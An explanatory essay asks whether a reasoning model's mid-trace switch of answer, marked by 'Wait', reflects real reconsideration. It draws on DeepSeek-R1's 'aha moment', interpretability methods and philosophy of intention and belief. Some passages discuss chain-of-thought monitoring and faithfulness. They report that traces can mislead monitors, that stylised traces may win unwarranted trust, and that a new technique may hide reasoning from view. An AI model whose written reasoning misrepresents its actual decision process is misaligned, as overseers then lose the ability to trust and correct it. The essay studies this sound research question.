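# Whether a Reasoning Model's Mid-Trace Change of Answer Is a Genuine Change of Mind

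## What happens when a reasoning model changes its answer partway

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the idea grew out of a 2022 prompting trick in which users asked ordinary language models to think step by step, and the models did better on simple logic and maths problems.

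In many traces, the model writes one result, then "wait" or "actually", then a different result. A person who talked like this would normally have changed their mind. It is harder to tell whether the model has, because training might produce the same words without a change of mind.

An invented example makes the pieces easier to see. A shop has 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 12 pens. How many are left? The trace reads: "7 × 8 = 54, so 42 are left. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so 44 are left." Here 42 is an intermediate answer, meaning one that the model states, or would give if someone stopped it, before the trace ends. The change from 42 to 44 has four parts:

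- the revision marker, "Wait", which announces a second look;
- the finding of an error, namely that 54 is the wrong product (the trace never states this outright, and a reader infers it from the clash between 54 and 56);
- the new working, which multiplies again and subtracts 12 from 56;
- the new answer, 44.

Any of these can occur without the others. A trace might run "Wait, let me check, 7 × 8 is 54, yes", which has a marker but leaves the error unfound. It might go from 54 to 56 with no marker. Or it might read "Wait, the shop gave away 10, so 44 are left", which reaches the right number through new working that leaves the real mistake uncorrected and adds another.

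### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs it picks one token accordingly and adds it to the end. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put this formally. The state sₜ at step t is the question followed by every token the model has written up to then. The model selects the next token, oₜ, given that state, and the new state is simply the old one with the token attached:

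sₜ₊₁ = sₜ; oₜ

The process stops when the model produces a special end token or runs out of its allowance.

This rule never removes a token. A person working on paper can cross out 54, but the model can only write more text after it. When the model writes "56", its input still includes "54", "42" and the word "Wait", and all three influence what comes next. In training text, an objection tends to follow "Wait", so writing it makes an objection more likely. The word may therefore help cause the correction that it appears to reflect.

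Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and an algorithm adjusts it to make the attempts with higher reward more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes a simple form in which the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The pens trace would receive 1, as would a trace that wrote 56 straight away or a page of nonsense that ended in 44. The algorithm used for the model in the next part of this story compares a group of attempts at the same question and, as Liu and colleagues explain, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. "Wait" is therefore credited for 44 whether or not it helped produce that answer.

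When a trace does not state an answer, the most direct way to find out which one the model is heading for is to cut the trace off and make the model answer at once. This is called a forced answer. If someone cuts the pens trace just before "Wait" and the model answers 44, then it was already able to give the right answer before it wrote any of the words that seem to explain the change.

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information from those numbers, such as whether the coming answer will be 42 or 44. Activations can carry information that never appears in the text. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a version fine-tuned for reasoning, and found that the original model's activations already differed between reflective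 and unreflective states, although it rarely wrote anything reflective. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Steering tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes in its output, such as how often it writes "wait" or whether it switches its answer.

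### The "aha moment"

The passage that made these changes of answer famous came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no stage in which it imitated worked solutions. The passage appears in both *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek posted online in January 2025, and a later version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published that September.

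The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. A partly trained version of the model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The printed text then skips some lines and resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model writes that it will re-evaluate step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again, and the printed text ends there.

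Squaring an equation can introduce false solutions, and it does here. The fourth-degree equation has four real roots, which add up to 0, while the original has a single solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A solver who had just read the sum off the fourth-degree equation would have had good reason to stop at that point. But the printed lines contain no mention of false solutions or any other mistake. The algebra before the marker is correct as far as it goes, and the algebra after it repeats the same first step. Compared with the pens example, the passage has a marker and the beginning of some new working but no stated error or new answer, so it is weak evidence of an insight.

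DeepSeek's researchers still treated the passage as significant. In their caption, they write that the model learns "to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone" and call the passage an aha moment for them too. In the main text, they link the phrase to a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer traces may account for part of the spike, because the researchers doubled the maximum output length at about step 8,200 and report that response length jumped as a result.

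People understandably took the passage for insight, though d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, doubt that what models do fits the classical account of insight. The model's output described the moment as an insight without being asked to. The reward covered only the correctness of the final answer and the use of the required format, and the researchers had deliberately kept advice on how to reason out of their instructions. Over training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The story also seemed to match the classical account from psychology, which describes insight as an abrupt restructuring of a problem. The standard example is Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, who stacked boxes to reach bananas.

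Other researchers soon treated the aha moment as something a model either had or lacked. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) included a yes-or-no row for it in a table of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result with images, and questioned whether attempts without it were valid reproductions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) described it as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text, often signalled by "wait" or "alternatively".

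*Logic-RL* (2025) distinguished two meanings of "aha moment", a sudden gain in reasoning ability during training and a model's writing those words. The model in that study did neither. It showed reflection and checking by the tenth training step, and words such as "check" and "verify" then gradually became more common. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had started, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. One answer included the line "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

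A base model can pick up such phrases from its training text. The supplement to the *Nature* paper acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, have since traced "wait" through many openly released models and found that it comes mostly from training data and that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it. The word may still affect a model's reasoning once the model has learned it, but we can no longer read the passage as insight on the grounds that the behaviour had no source in the training data.

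DeepSeek also issued a warning about DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, but it got much less attention than the passage. Before R1's reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned it on several thousand traces that human annotators and another language model had helped rewrite in a conversational, first-person style, because users find such traces more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the style may win "unwarranted trust" and attributes the vivid reasoning patterns mainly to heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. Many later studies use R1 or smaller models that learned from its outputs, so the "I" and some of the chattiness in their traces come from DeepSeek's decision to use that style.

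### Two readings of the same words

One reading of the pens example is that the model reconsidered its answer for a reason. Reconsideration means reopening a question that had been treated as settled, and revision means replacing the earlier answer. On this reading, the model had settled on 42, reopened the question because the product 54 was wrong, and changed its answer to 44 for that reason.

The other reading is that "Wait" is a verbal habit. During training, traces with a "wait" and a second attempt often ended in right answers, so the model learned to write them, and it now does so occasionally whether or not anything is wrong. On this reading, the second attempt is a new calculation that comes out right because the model usually multiplies correctly, and the mistake in the first attempt has no effect on what follows.

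Both readings fit the printed words, but they differ on what the model would have written if the first line had said 56. They can also both be partly true, because a model could write "wait" by rote and then run a check whose result depends on whether the first line was wrong.

Whether the change of mind is genuine matters most to people who read traces as evidence of how a model reached a decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls readable traces a boon for AI safety researchers and tests whether they are faithful to what the model actually does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the ability to monitor models through their traces as a safeguard. Suppose a monitor finds the line "Wait, that would break the rules" followed by a change of plan. If the model revised for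 a reason, the line is good evidence that the rule caused the change and that a similar rule would matter next time. If the line is a habit, the monitor has learned very little about what the model will do when no such phrase appears.

Researchers disagree sharply about how much of this evidence to accept. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that traces are more like "mumblings" that help a model retrieve a likely answer, whatever the words mean, much as muttering can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Whether revisions make answers more accurate is a separate dispute, because a revision can be right or wrong whether it comes from reasoning or habit.

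### Who can read the traces

In 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw traces of their leading models. Anthropic tells developers that the text they see is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". Google adopted this policy last, and Drew reported in *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?* that its users protested.

A summary of a reasoning trace is poor evidence of whether the model genuinely changed its mind, because the summarizer may drop a "wait", add one, or leave out a wrong turn. Counting revision markers in a summary would measure the summary's style.

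Researchers can instead use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read everything it writes. DeepSeek released both R1-Zero and R1 this way. Researchers can also edit a trace and restart the model from that point, which they need to do to force an answer at a chosen point or to plant an error and see how the model continues. Probes and steering require access to the model's activations, which open weights also allow. Studying the effects of training requires copies of a model from different stages of training. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained their own from the open Qwen2.5 and Llama models, while Kou and colleagues used the published stages of OLMo-3.

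The drawback is that most of the evidence comes from models weaker than the ones people use most. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics of the traces, all accepted that failures found in small open models may not occur in the newest systems. Those systems may also write out less of their reasoning. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its "thinking". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that identifies the technique as recurrent depth and says it lets the model work outside the usual written sequence. Such a model could change its answer from 42 to 44 without writing down either the mistake or the "wait".

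## What philosophers of action mean by reconsideration

Philosophers of action distinguish reconsidering from changing one's mind, though in everyday speech the two are almost the same. Many of them start from the account Michael Bratman gave in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman was writing about plans, such as an intention to fly home on Sunday. The answer to a sum is not a plan, so parts of his account will not fit the pens example. But much of his detailed work on when it makes sense to reopen something settled does fit.

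### Why plans resist reconsideration

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some in advance. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. If Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he can arrange to see an old friend that afternoon, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he lands. These arrangements would be useless if he kept reconsidering whether to fly. Bratman therefore counts a disposition not to reconsider as part of what an intention is.

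The resistance has limits, and Bratman sorts new beliefs by whether they call for reconsideration. Some require it. Someone who learns that there is no Sunday flight cannot rationally go on intending to take it. Others give no reason to reconsider, because they only add support to the plan. Between these are what he calls prima facie triggers, which weaken the case for a plan without making the plan impossible. In his example, a man has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. He arrives and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, although he can afford them, or he learns on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. Either discovery raises the question of whether he should reconsider.

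Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement about what is desirable given what one knows now. If the judgement turns out to rest on a mistake, there is in general no reason to act on it. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the trouble of reopening the question. Suppose someone plans to see a play but could hear a quartet instead. If he would still choose the play after reconsidering, this is a wouldn't-change case. If he would reasonably switch to the quartet, it is a would-change case, but he may still be better off not reconsidering, because thinking it over takes time and he may have arranged other things around the play. Bratman calls the case would-change/worth-it when the benefit of switching outweighs the trouble of reconsidering, and would-change/not-worth-it when it does not. In a not-worth-it case, he can reasonably stay with the play even though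 he would reasonably have switched if he had reconsidered.

### Habits of reconsideration

To find out whether reconsidering is worth it, a person would have to work out what they would decide, and by then they would already be reconsidering.

Bratman argues that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and that anyone who did so regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up". Usually people either carry on with the plan or start rethinking it straight away, depending on their habits, including what catches their attention and what strikes them as a problem. Such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effects on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires are good enough. Following a reasonable habit is also reasonable, even on an occasion when it leads someone to keep a plan they would have done better to reconsider. Bratman calls this a two-tier account, because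 good effects justify the habit and the habit justifies the individual response. Ideally the habit would lead people to reconsider only when doing so was worthwhile, but he does not expect anyone's habits to be that precise.

J. J. C. Smart raised a well-known objection to theories of this kind. If a rule is justified only by its good effects, keeping to it when breaking it would plainly have better effects looks like "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman replies by restricting his account. He holds that people are obliged to reconsider, whatever their habits, when it is obvious to them that reconsidering would be worth it and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement.

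Suppose researchers showed that a model writes "wait" out of habit. On Bratman's account, most human reconsideration also begins from habit, so this finding would not disqualify the revision that follows as a genuine change of mind. The habit would explain why the model re-examined its answer, but not why it reached the result it did. For the sceptical reading of the pens example to be right, the mistake in the first line must also have had no effect on the second attempt, and proof of the habit is not evidence of that.

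### Bratman's conjecture about artificial planners

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) outlined a design for an artificial agent with limited resources, in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do. In his 1992 paper, Bratman conjectures that such an agent could follow its habits more strictly than a thoughtful person should.

The conjecture comes out of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make you ill but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason left to drink. Since you can see this coming, it is hard to form the intention. Edward McClennen argued that you should be the kind of person who sticks to such plans, because that kind of person gets the money. Bratman disagrees, since by the afternoon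 it would be obvious to any reflective person that drinking is pointless. An engineer designing a planning system, by contrast, can build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, without an exception for obvious cases if the system does better without one.

By that standard, a model that wrote "wait" after every third line could be a well-designed reasoner, as long as the practice improved its results on average. But this would justify only the practice, and a particular change from 42 to 44 might still have nothing to do with the mistake in 54.

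Smith, who replied to Bratman in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), saw no basis for distinguishing people from machines here. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its tasks, and while it works on one it leaves others alone. Smith argued that the stability of intentions can be a by-product of this scheduling. He also denied that human reflection can override every rule of practical reasoning. If he is right, the 54 in the pens trace may have stayed briefly only because the next task was a subtraction, and the same could be true for a person doing the sum on paper.

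### Whether to reopen, and what to change

Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates two questions. The reconsideration question is when an agent should reopen something it had settled. The revision question, which comes up only if the agent then chooses something new, is how the rest of its plans should change to fit. In his example, you have booked trains and a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, and then one of your favourite artists announces a show near Washington. The announcement may lead you to reconsider, and you might still decide to go to New York. If you choose the concert, you also have to cancel the hotel.

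Cariani requires the trigger for reconsideration to take less effort than deliberation, because otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch all the time. The trigger must therefore be an imperfect predictor of the outcome of deliberation, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary.

Tileworld, a test environment that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette designed, shows how this works. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. In Pollack and Ringuette's version, the agent reconsiders its current target only when

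points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

where v is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose that v is 3, the current hole is worth 5 points and a new one worth 9 appears. The difference is 4, so the agent reconsiders. It then carries out a fuller calculation of each hole's "likely value":

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 · dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum covers the tiles needed to fill it. Suppose each hole needs one tile. If the current hole is 2 steps from the agent and 1 step from its tile, its likely value is 5/(2 + 2) = 1.25. If the new hole is 6 steps from the agent and 3 from its tile, its likely value is 9/(6 + 6) = 0.75. The agent therefore carries on towards the old hole. It has reconsidered its plan without revising it, and the trigger, which takes little computation, worked as intended even though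 it led to no change.

Cariani's own proposal extends the trigger beyond points. On this view, the agent should reconsider when an alternative is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Each respect has its own threshold for what counts as much better.

In the pens trace, "Wait" concerns whether to reconsider. A trigger that takes little computation might be a tendency to doubt any product of 7 and 8, because people often get it wrong. This would sometimes produce a "wait" after a correct 56, followed by a check that confirms it. A "wait" after a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the word is empty, since any trigger simple enough to be useful will give some false alarms. But for a calculation this small, multiplying again takes hardly more work than deciding whether to. Cariani accepts that a separate trigger may be redundant when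 deliberation is that simple, so his requirement matters more for a long proof than for 7 × 8.

The new answer bears on the question of revision. Once 56 replaces 54, the number of pens left must change too. A trace that corrected the product but still concluded that 42 pens were left would be like a traveller who goes to the concert but keeps paying for the hotel in New York.

In Bratman's and Cariani's examples the agent learns something new, such as a price or an announcement, whereas nothing new arrives from outside between "42 are left" and "Wait". David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested agents in Tileworld that reconsidered at every tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only after finishing the current task. Cariani reports that the agents that finished the task first did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.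 A Tileworld agent knows where the holes are and what they are worth, so its reason to reconsider is that the world may have changed. The value of 7 × 8 never changes, but a model that sometimes multiplies wrongly still has a reason to check its answer.

Cariani thinks a good trigger for reconsideration should depend on what has changed in the agent or its surroundings, not just on how much time has passed. If a model's "waits" came at regular intervals regardless of what it had just written, they would follow a clock-driven policy, but they could still lead to real checks.

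### Bad revisions and abandoned plans

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it, which is useful for reading traces. Fully reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, so that it is no longer fixed while you think. Rehearsing it means reminding yourself of it, and perhaps of your reasons, while leaving it in force. A smoker who has resolved to quit needs to rehearse the resolution quite often, because otherwise he may light a cigarette before he notices. Reconsidering it when he badly wants a cigarette is dangerous, and Holton compares this to removing the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He treats rehearsal and reconsideration as two ends of a continuum.

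In the trace "Wait, let me check, 7 × 8 is 54, yes", the model reconsidered its answer if it multiplied again and made the same mistake. If it just repeated its earlier line, it rehearsed the answer without reconsidering it. The words and the final answer would be the same in both cases.

Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. This definition assumes that a revision can be genuine even when it is unreasonable. Similarly, a model that miscounts and changes a correct answer of 44 to 46 may have changed its answer for a reason, even though the reason was bad.

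He also argues that a reason not to reconsider a decision is not necessarily a reason not to revise it once you have started reconsidering. His 2009 lecture notes, *Strength of Will*, give the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. You could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but you expect more attacks, so you decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. You can rationally carry this out without reconsidering, even though a fresh calculation would favour a single missile. But if you do reconsider and conclude that you should fire one missile, firing the barrage anyway would be irrational. By the same reasoning, a model may be excused for never checking 54, but not if it checks, finds 56 and still keeps 42.

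Carl Ginet, in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, suggests that it is rational to hold to an ordinary resolution even when you expect your judgement to shift, because when you make the resolution you think the later judgement would be mistaken. People working out 7 × 8 don't expect temptation to distort their later judgement of the answer, so an earlier answer to a sum has no special authority over a later one.

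People also drop plans without reconsidering them. Bratman's 1987 book sets this possibility aside in a footnote, remarking that in an earthquake he might just abandon his intention to play bridge that night. Piotr Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, thinks such cases are too common to ignore. He argues that when circumstances are unstable, sensible planners often replace parts of a plan without first reconsidering it, and he proposes a norm of "plasticity", a readiness to modify plans in response to new information about one's surroundings. In one of his examples, a traveller has a loose plan to visit Japan as part of seeing Asia, hears that a tsunami has flooded the area, and starts planning a visit to Singapore. The earthquake is a clearer case, because the traveller could be said to reconsider very quickly, while someone running out of a shaking building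 doesn't deliberate about whether to play bridge.

Makowski's cases suggest another description of the pens trace. Perhaps the model simply worked the sum again and replaced 42 without reconsidering it. That could be a good way to get sums right. The word "Wait" suggests reconsideration, but the model could have written it without reconsidering anything.

### From plans to answers

An answer to a sum is a judgement about what is true, so we need to ask how much of this account of intentions also applies to judgements. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) gives some reason to think that it does apply. People make up their minds about what is true as well as about what to do, and Pamela Hieronymi argues that they can no more intend at will than believe at will. She holds that believing something means being committed to it in a way that leaves you answerable to questions about whether it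 is true. Richard Moran made a related point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone is asked whether she believes it will rain, she normally answers by thinking about the weather rather than inspecting her own mind, and in doing so she makes up her mind.

Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of reason for a belief. Constitutive reasons bear on whether the belief is true, as the butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. If you find such reasons convincing, you thereby believe that he is guilty. Extrinsic reasons are reasons to want to hold the belief. If your life depended on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and you were a terrible liar, you would have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But you could find that reason entirely convincing and still think he did it. In the pens example, the fact that 7 × 8 is 56 bears on whether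 42 pens are left. The fact that second attempts tend to earn reward bears only on whether writing one is useful, so it may explain why the model writes "Wait", but it could not be the model's reason for judging that 44 pens are left.

The analogy with plans fails here. When the theatre-goer stays for the play in a not-worth-it case, the effort of reconsidering helps make it reasonable to stay. Someone who leaves a sum unchecked for lack of time may also be reasonable, but the lack of time is no evidence that the sum is right. Effort and habit can settle whether to reopen a sum, but not what its result is. Holton makes the same point with a fanciful example in which a perverse god punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the divisions wrong, which would be irrational, or avoid long division whenever possible, which need not be.

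For questions of fact, the closest counterpart to Bratman's account is Jane Friedman's. In *Checking Again* (2019), she describes someone who turns off the stove, believes it is off, then wonders whether it really is and goes back to look. On her view, you can double-check only a question you have already settled, which requires at least believing an answer to it. Reopening the question means suspending judgement about it while you inquire. She sets aside "checks" that involve no inquiry, such as jiggling a lock a few extra times, which she says can be more like a tic than an investigation.

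A tic of this kind differs from Bratman's habits of reconsideration. His habits lead people to rethink something, whereas jiggling the lock replaces finding out whether it is locked. (Gilbert Ryle's contrast between drill and training is similar.) A model's "wait" could be either kind of habit. Friedman separates them by the person's aim, since a real inquirer wants to find something out, but we cannot simply assume that a model has such an aim. For a model, it is more practical to return to the question of what it would have written if the first line had said 56.

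On her account, the count of re-checks starts again when the answer changes. If a model changes its answer from 42 to 44, then writes "wait" and arrives at 44 again, the last step is a first double-check of 44, not a second one of 42. She also notes that repeating the same test soon stops adding much. You learn more by feeling whether the burner is cold than by looking at the stove dial for a fifth time. Similarly, adding up seven eights is a better check on 54 than reciting the multiplication table again.

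Other philosophers disagree about how far double-checking unsettles a belief. Eliran Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, argues that it can be rational to inquire into what you already know, because double-checking is a way of making sure that you know it. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, thinks that an inquirer may deliberately set aside some of what they know, which can make double-checking reasonable. By contrast, *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* discusses Andrea, who works out that a restaurant bill comes to $45 and then gets evidence that casts doubt on her reasoning. The paper argues that she ought to double-check, and that this duty conflicts with continuing to believe the sum in the meantime. A model with a record of multiplication errors is in a similar position. If Haziza and Weatherson are right, though, a model could check 42 properly without first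 giving it up, so a trace that shows no sign of doubt might still contain a real check.

All these accounts assume that the agent has already settled something that can be reopened. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges that assumption for plans, drawing on reinforcement learning as a cognitive-science theory of how agents choose. In the version it favours, an agent uses a model of its environment to simulate where its actions might lead, and this simulation is both planning and deliberation. Bratman says that forming an intention ends deliberation, but on this view it would not. The abstract cites experiments in which people make a series of linked choices, and their early choices reflect the probabilities and rewards of the later stages. This is good evidence that people look ahead when they choose, but weaker evidence against Bratman, who can agree that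 people look ahead before settling on a plan and still say that they mostly don't reconsider it afterwards.

The worry is more serious for the pens trace, because it is unclear whether the model ever settled on 42. It more plausibly settled on the product, 54, since it goes on to subtract 12 from it, much as Bratman arranges his weekend around the Sunday flight. Nothing in the trace depends on 42 before "Wait" appears, and if 42 was only the next thing the model wrote, the model had no settled answer to reopen.

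## Whether an intermediate answer is a belief that can be revised

People can change their minds about how many pens are left only if they already had a view on it. Someone who writes "42 are left" usually believes it, but they might be trying out a number or noting a rough figure to check later. What would make them give up that answer depends on which of these they are doing, and switching to 44 would be a change of mind in only some of these cases.

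### What "42 are left" might express

The most obvious way to interpret an intermediate answer is as a belief. A person who believes that 42 pens are left treats the question as settled and relies on that number. To give it up, they need a reason to think it is false or to distrust how they got it.

The sentence might instead express a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence and write as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.51 in 42 and 0.49 in 44, and writes the answer with the higher credence. A tiny shift would flip the written answer and look much bigger than it was. Under the Bayesian rule for such shifts, someone with credences P₀ who learns E should adopt P₁ = P₀(· | E), their old credences conditional on E. The rule works badly for sums. Julia Staffel points out in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* that, under the theory,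 a person must have a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however little they have thought about it. If the same goes for arithmetic, an ideal Bayesian was never unsure that 7 × 8 is 56 and could not find it out by calculating.

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing something, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, from accepting it, which is having a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. The same year, Bratman tied acceptance to context. Someone might take the highest estimate for granted when budgeting for building work, but not when betting on the final bill. People can drop what they accept once it stops being useful, without having found a mistake. Acceptance fits 54, which the model uses as a premise, better than it fits 42. But philosophers usually treat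 acceptance as voluntary, and it is hard to say what would count as a model choosing its premises.

Supposition is weaker still. A trace might read "Suppose 42 are left. Then there were 54 to start with, which is wrong." Dropping the 42 is not a change of mind, because the supposition was only a way to see what followed. The pens trace has no "suppose", but anyone counting changes of answer across many traces needs to leave out such trial values.

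### Attitudes held midway through reasoning

Staffel's own proposal suits reasoning traces best. In one of her examples, a murderer frames Fred, and Detective Fletcher's first look at the evidence leaves her 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes through the same evidence more carefully, notices inconsistencies, and drops to 2%. Staffel calls the 90% a transitional attitude, because Fletcher held it before she had finished working out what her evidence showed. The 2% is a terminal attitude, one that concludes a piece of reasoning. Credences and suspended judgements can be either, but Staffel, following Friedman, thinks that belief can only be terminal, because it settles the question. Transitional attitudes have a "throwaway" nature, and people are reluctant to assert them or act on them unless they have to.

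Another of her examples closely resembles a forced answer. Una, a logic student, must say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. She starts out 50% confident that it is, writes out a truth table and reaches 80%. She begins a proof as a check, runs out of time and quickly writes "tautology". Her answer shows which way she was leaning, but she hadn't finished thinking about the question. The same may be true of a model when researchers cut off its trace.

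Some conclusions people reach midway are terminal, though. Fletcher finds filtered cigarette butts at the scene, remembers that Fred smokes the same brand without filters, and concludes that the butts are not Fred's. This settles whether the butts are Fred's but leaves open who the murderer is. The step "7 × 8 = 54" looks similar, so replacing it could reopen a settled question even if 42 was provisional.

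Whether 42 was provisional depends on what the model was going to do next. Staffel holds that reasoning ends when the reasoner completes the procedure they are using, so Una's preliminary result could be a less careful student's final answer. If a model has learned to check every total before it finishes, 42 is transitional and the move to 44 is an ordinary step in unfinished reasoning. If it normally stops after stating a total, 42 was its conclusion, and it reopened the question when it wrote "Wait". So the more regularly a model checks its answers, the less any one correction overturns a settled view, even when every check is real.

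In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel argues that when someone gets evidence that they may have reasoned badly, their conclusion is no longer justified as a terminal attitude, though it may still be justified as a transitional, or provisional, one. On this view, a well-founded "Wait" would make 42 provisional before another answer replaced it. Her 2025 book, *Unfinished Business*, gives transitional attitudes their own, more lenient standards of rationality. By these standards, Fletcher was right to suspect Fred at first, because Manny had planted evidence against Fred. Nothing in the pens problem points to 54, so the model's first answer was a mistake even by these standards.

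### Three theories of belief

If 42 was meant to be the model's conclusion, whether it was also a belief depends on what belief is. On a dispositional theory, believing that 42 pens are left means being disposed to act as if 42 are left. A model with that belief would answer 8 if asked how many more pens would make 50, and 21 if asked for half of what remained. Researchers can test this more thoroughly with a model than with a person, because they can copy the trace up to "42 are left" several times, add a different question to each copy, and check whether the answers are consistent.

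*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories of belief to language agents, which use a language model to record observations and plans and then act on these notes. It concludes that many accounts of belief would count the notes as beliefs. The line "42 are left" is also a note that the model reads back. But designers build language agents so that the notes guide what the agent does, while an outcome reward does not require a line in a reasoning trace to guide what the model does.

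Representational theories require that, to believe 42 pens are left, a system must have an internal state that represents this and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think language models do well on the first requirement. They describe a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Steering can then test whether the model uses the information the probes read. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about the second requirement, because they don't yet know whether these representations guide behaviour consistently enough to count as beliefs.

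Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that someone has a belief if the best overall interpretation of their behaviour includes that belief. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, presents this view through an imaginary Ideal Interpreter, whose judgements about a person's beliefs necessarily match what that person believes. Anyone who read only the pens trace would say that the model believed the answer was 42 and then changed its mind. An ideal interpreter would also know what the model writes when the first line is correct, and that knowledge could overturn this interpretation.

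Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you ought to revise it when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do this only if you can. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it answers, so it may seem unable to revise any belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss Helton's argument, reply that models do learn from the text in front of them. They suggest that the weights hold fixed, standing representations, while the activations hold current ones that can change.

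This reply suggests a different description of the pens trace. The weights probably already stored 7 × 8 = 56, in which case "54" was a slip, like that of a person who knows their tables and misspeaks. But the weights contained nothing about this particular shop, so the model may have changed its view of how many pens were left without changing its view of 7 × 8.

### Four criteria for language models

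Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Models may not have preferences, and they cannot collect on the bets that economists use to get people to reveal their beliefs. But researchers can see everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

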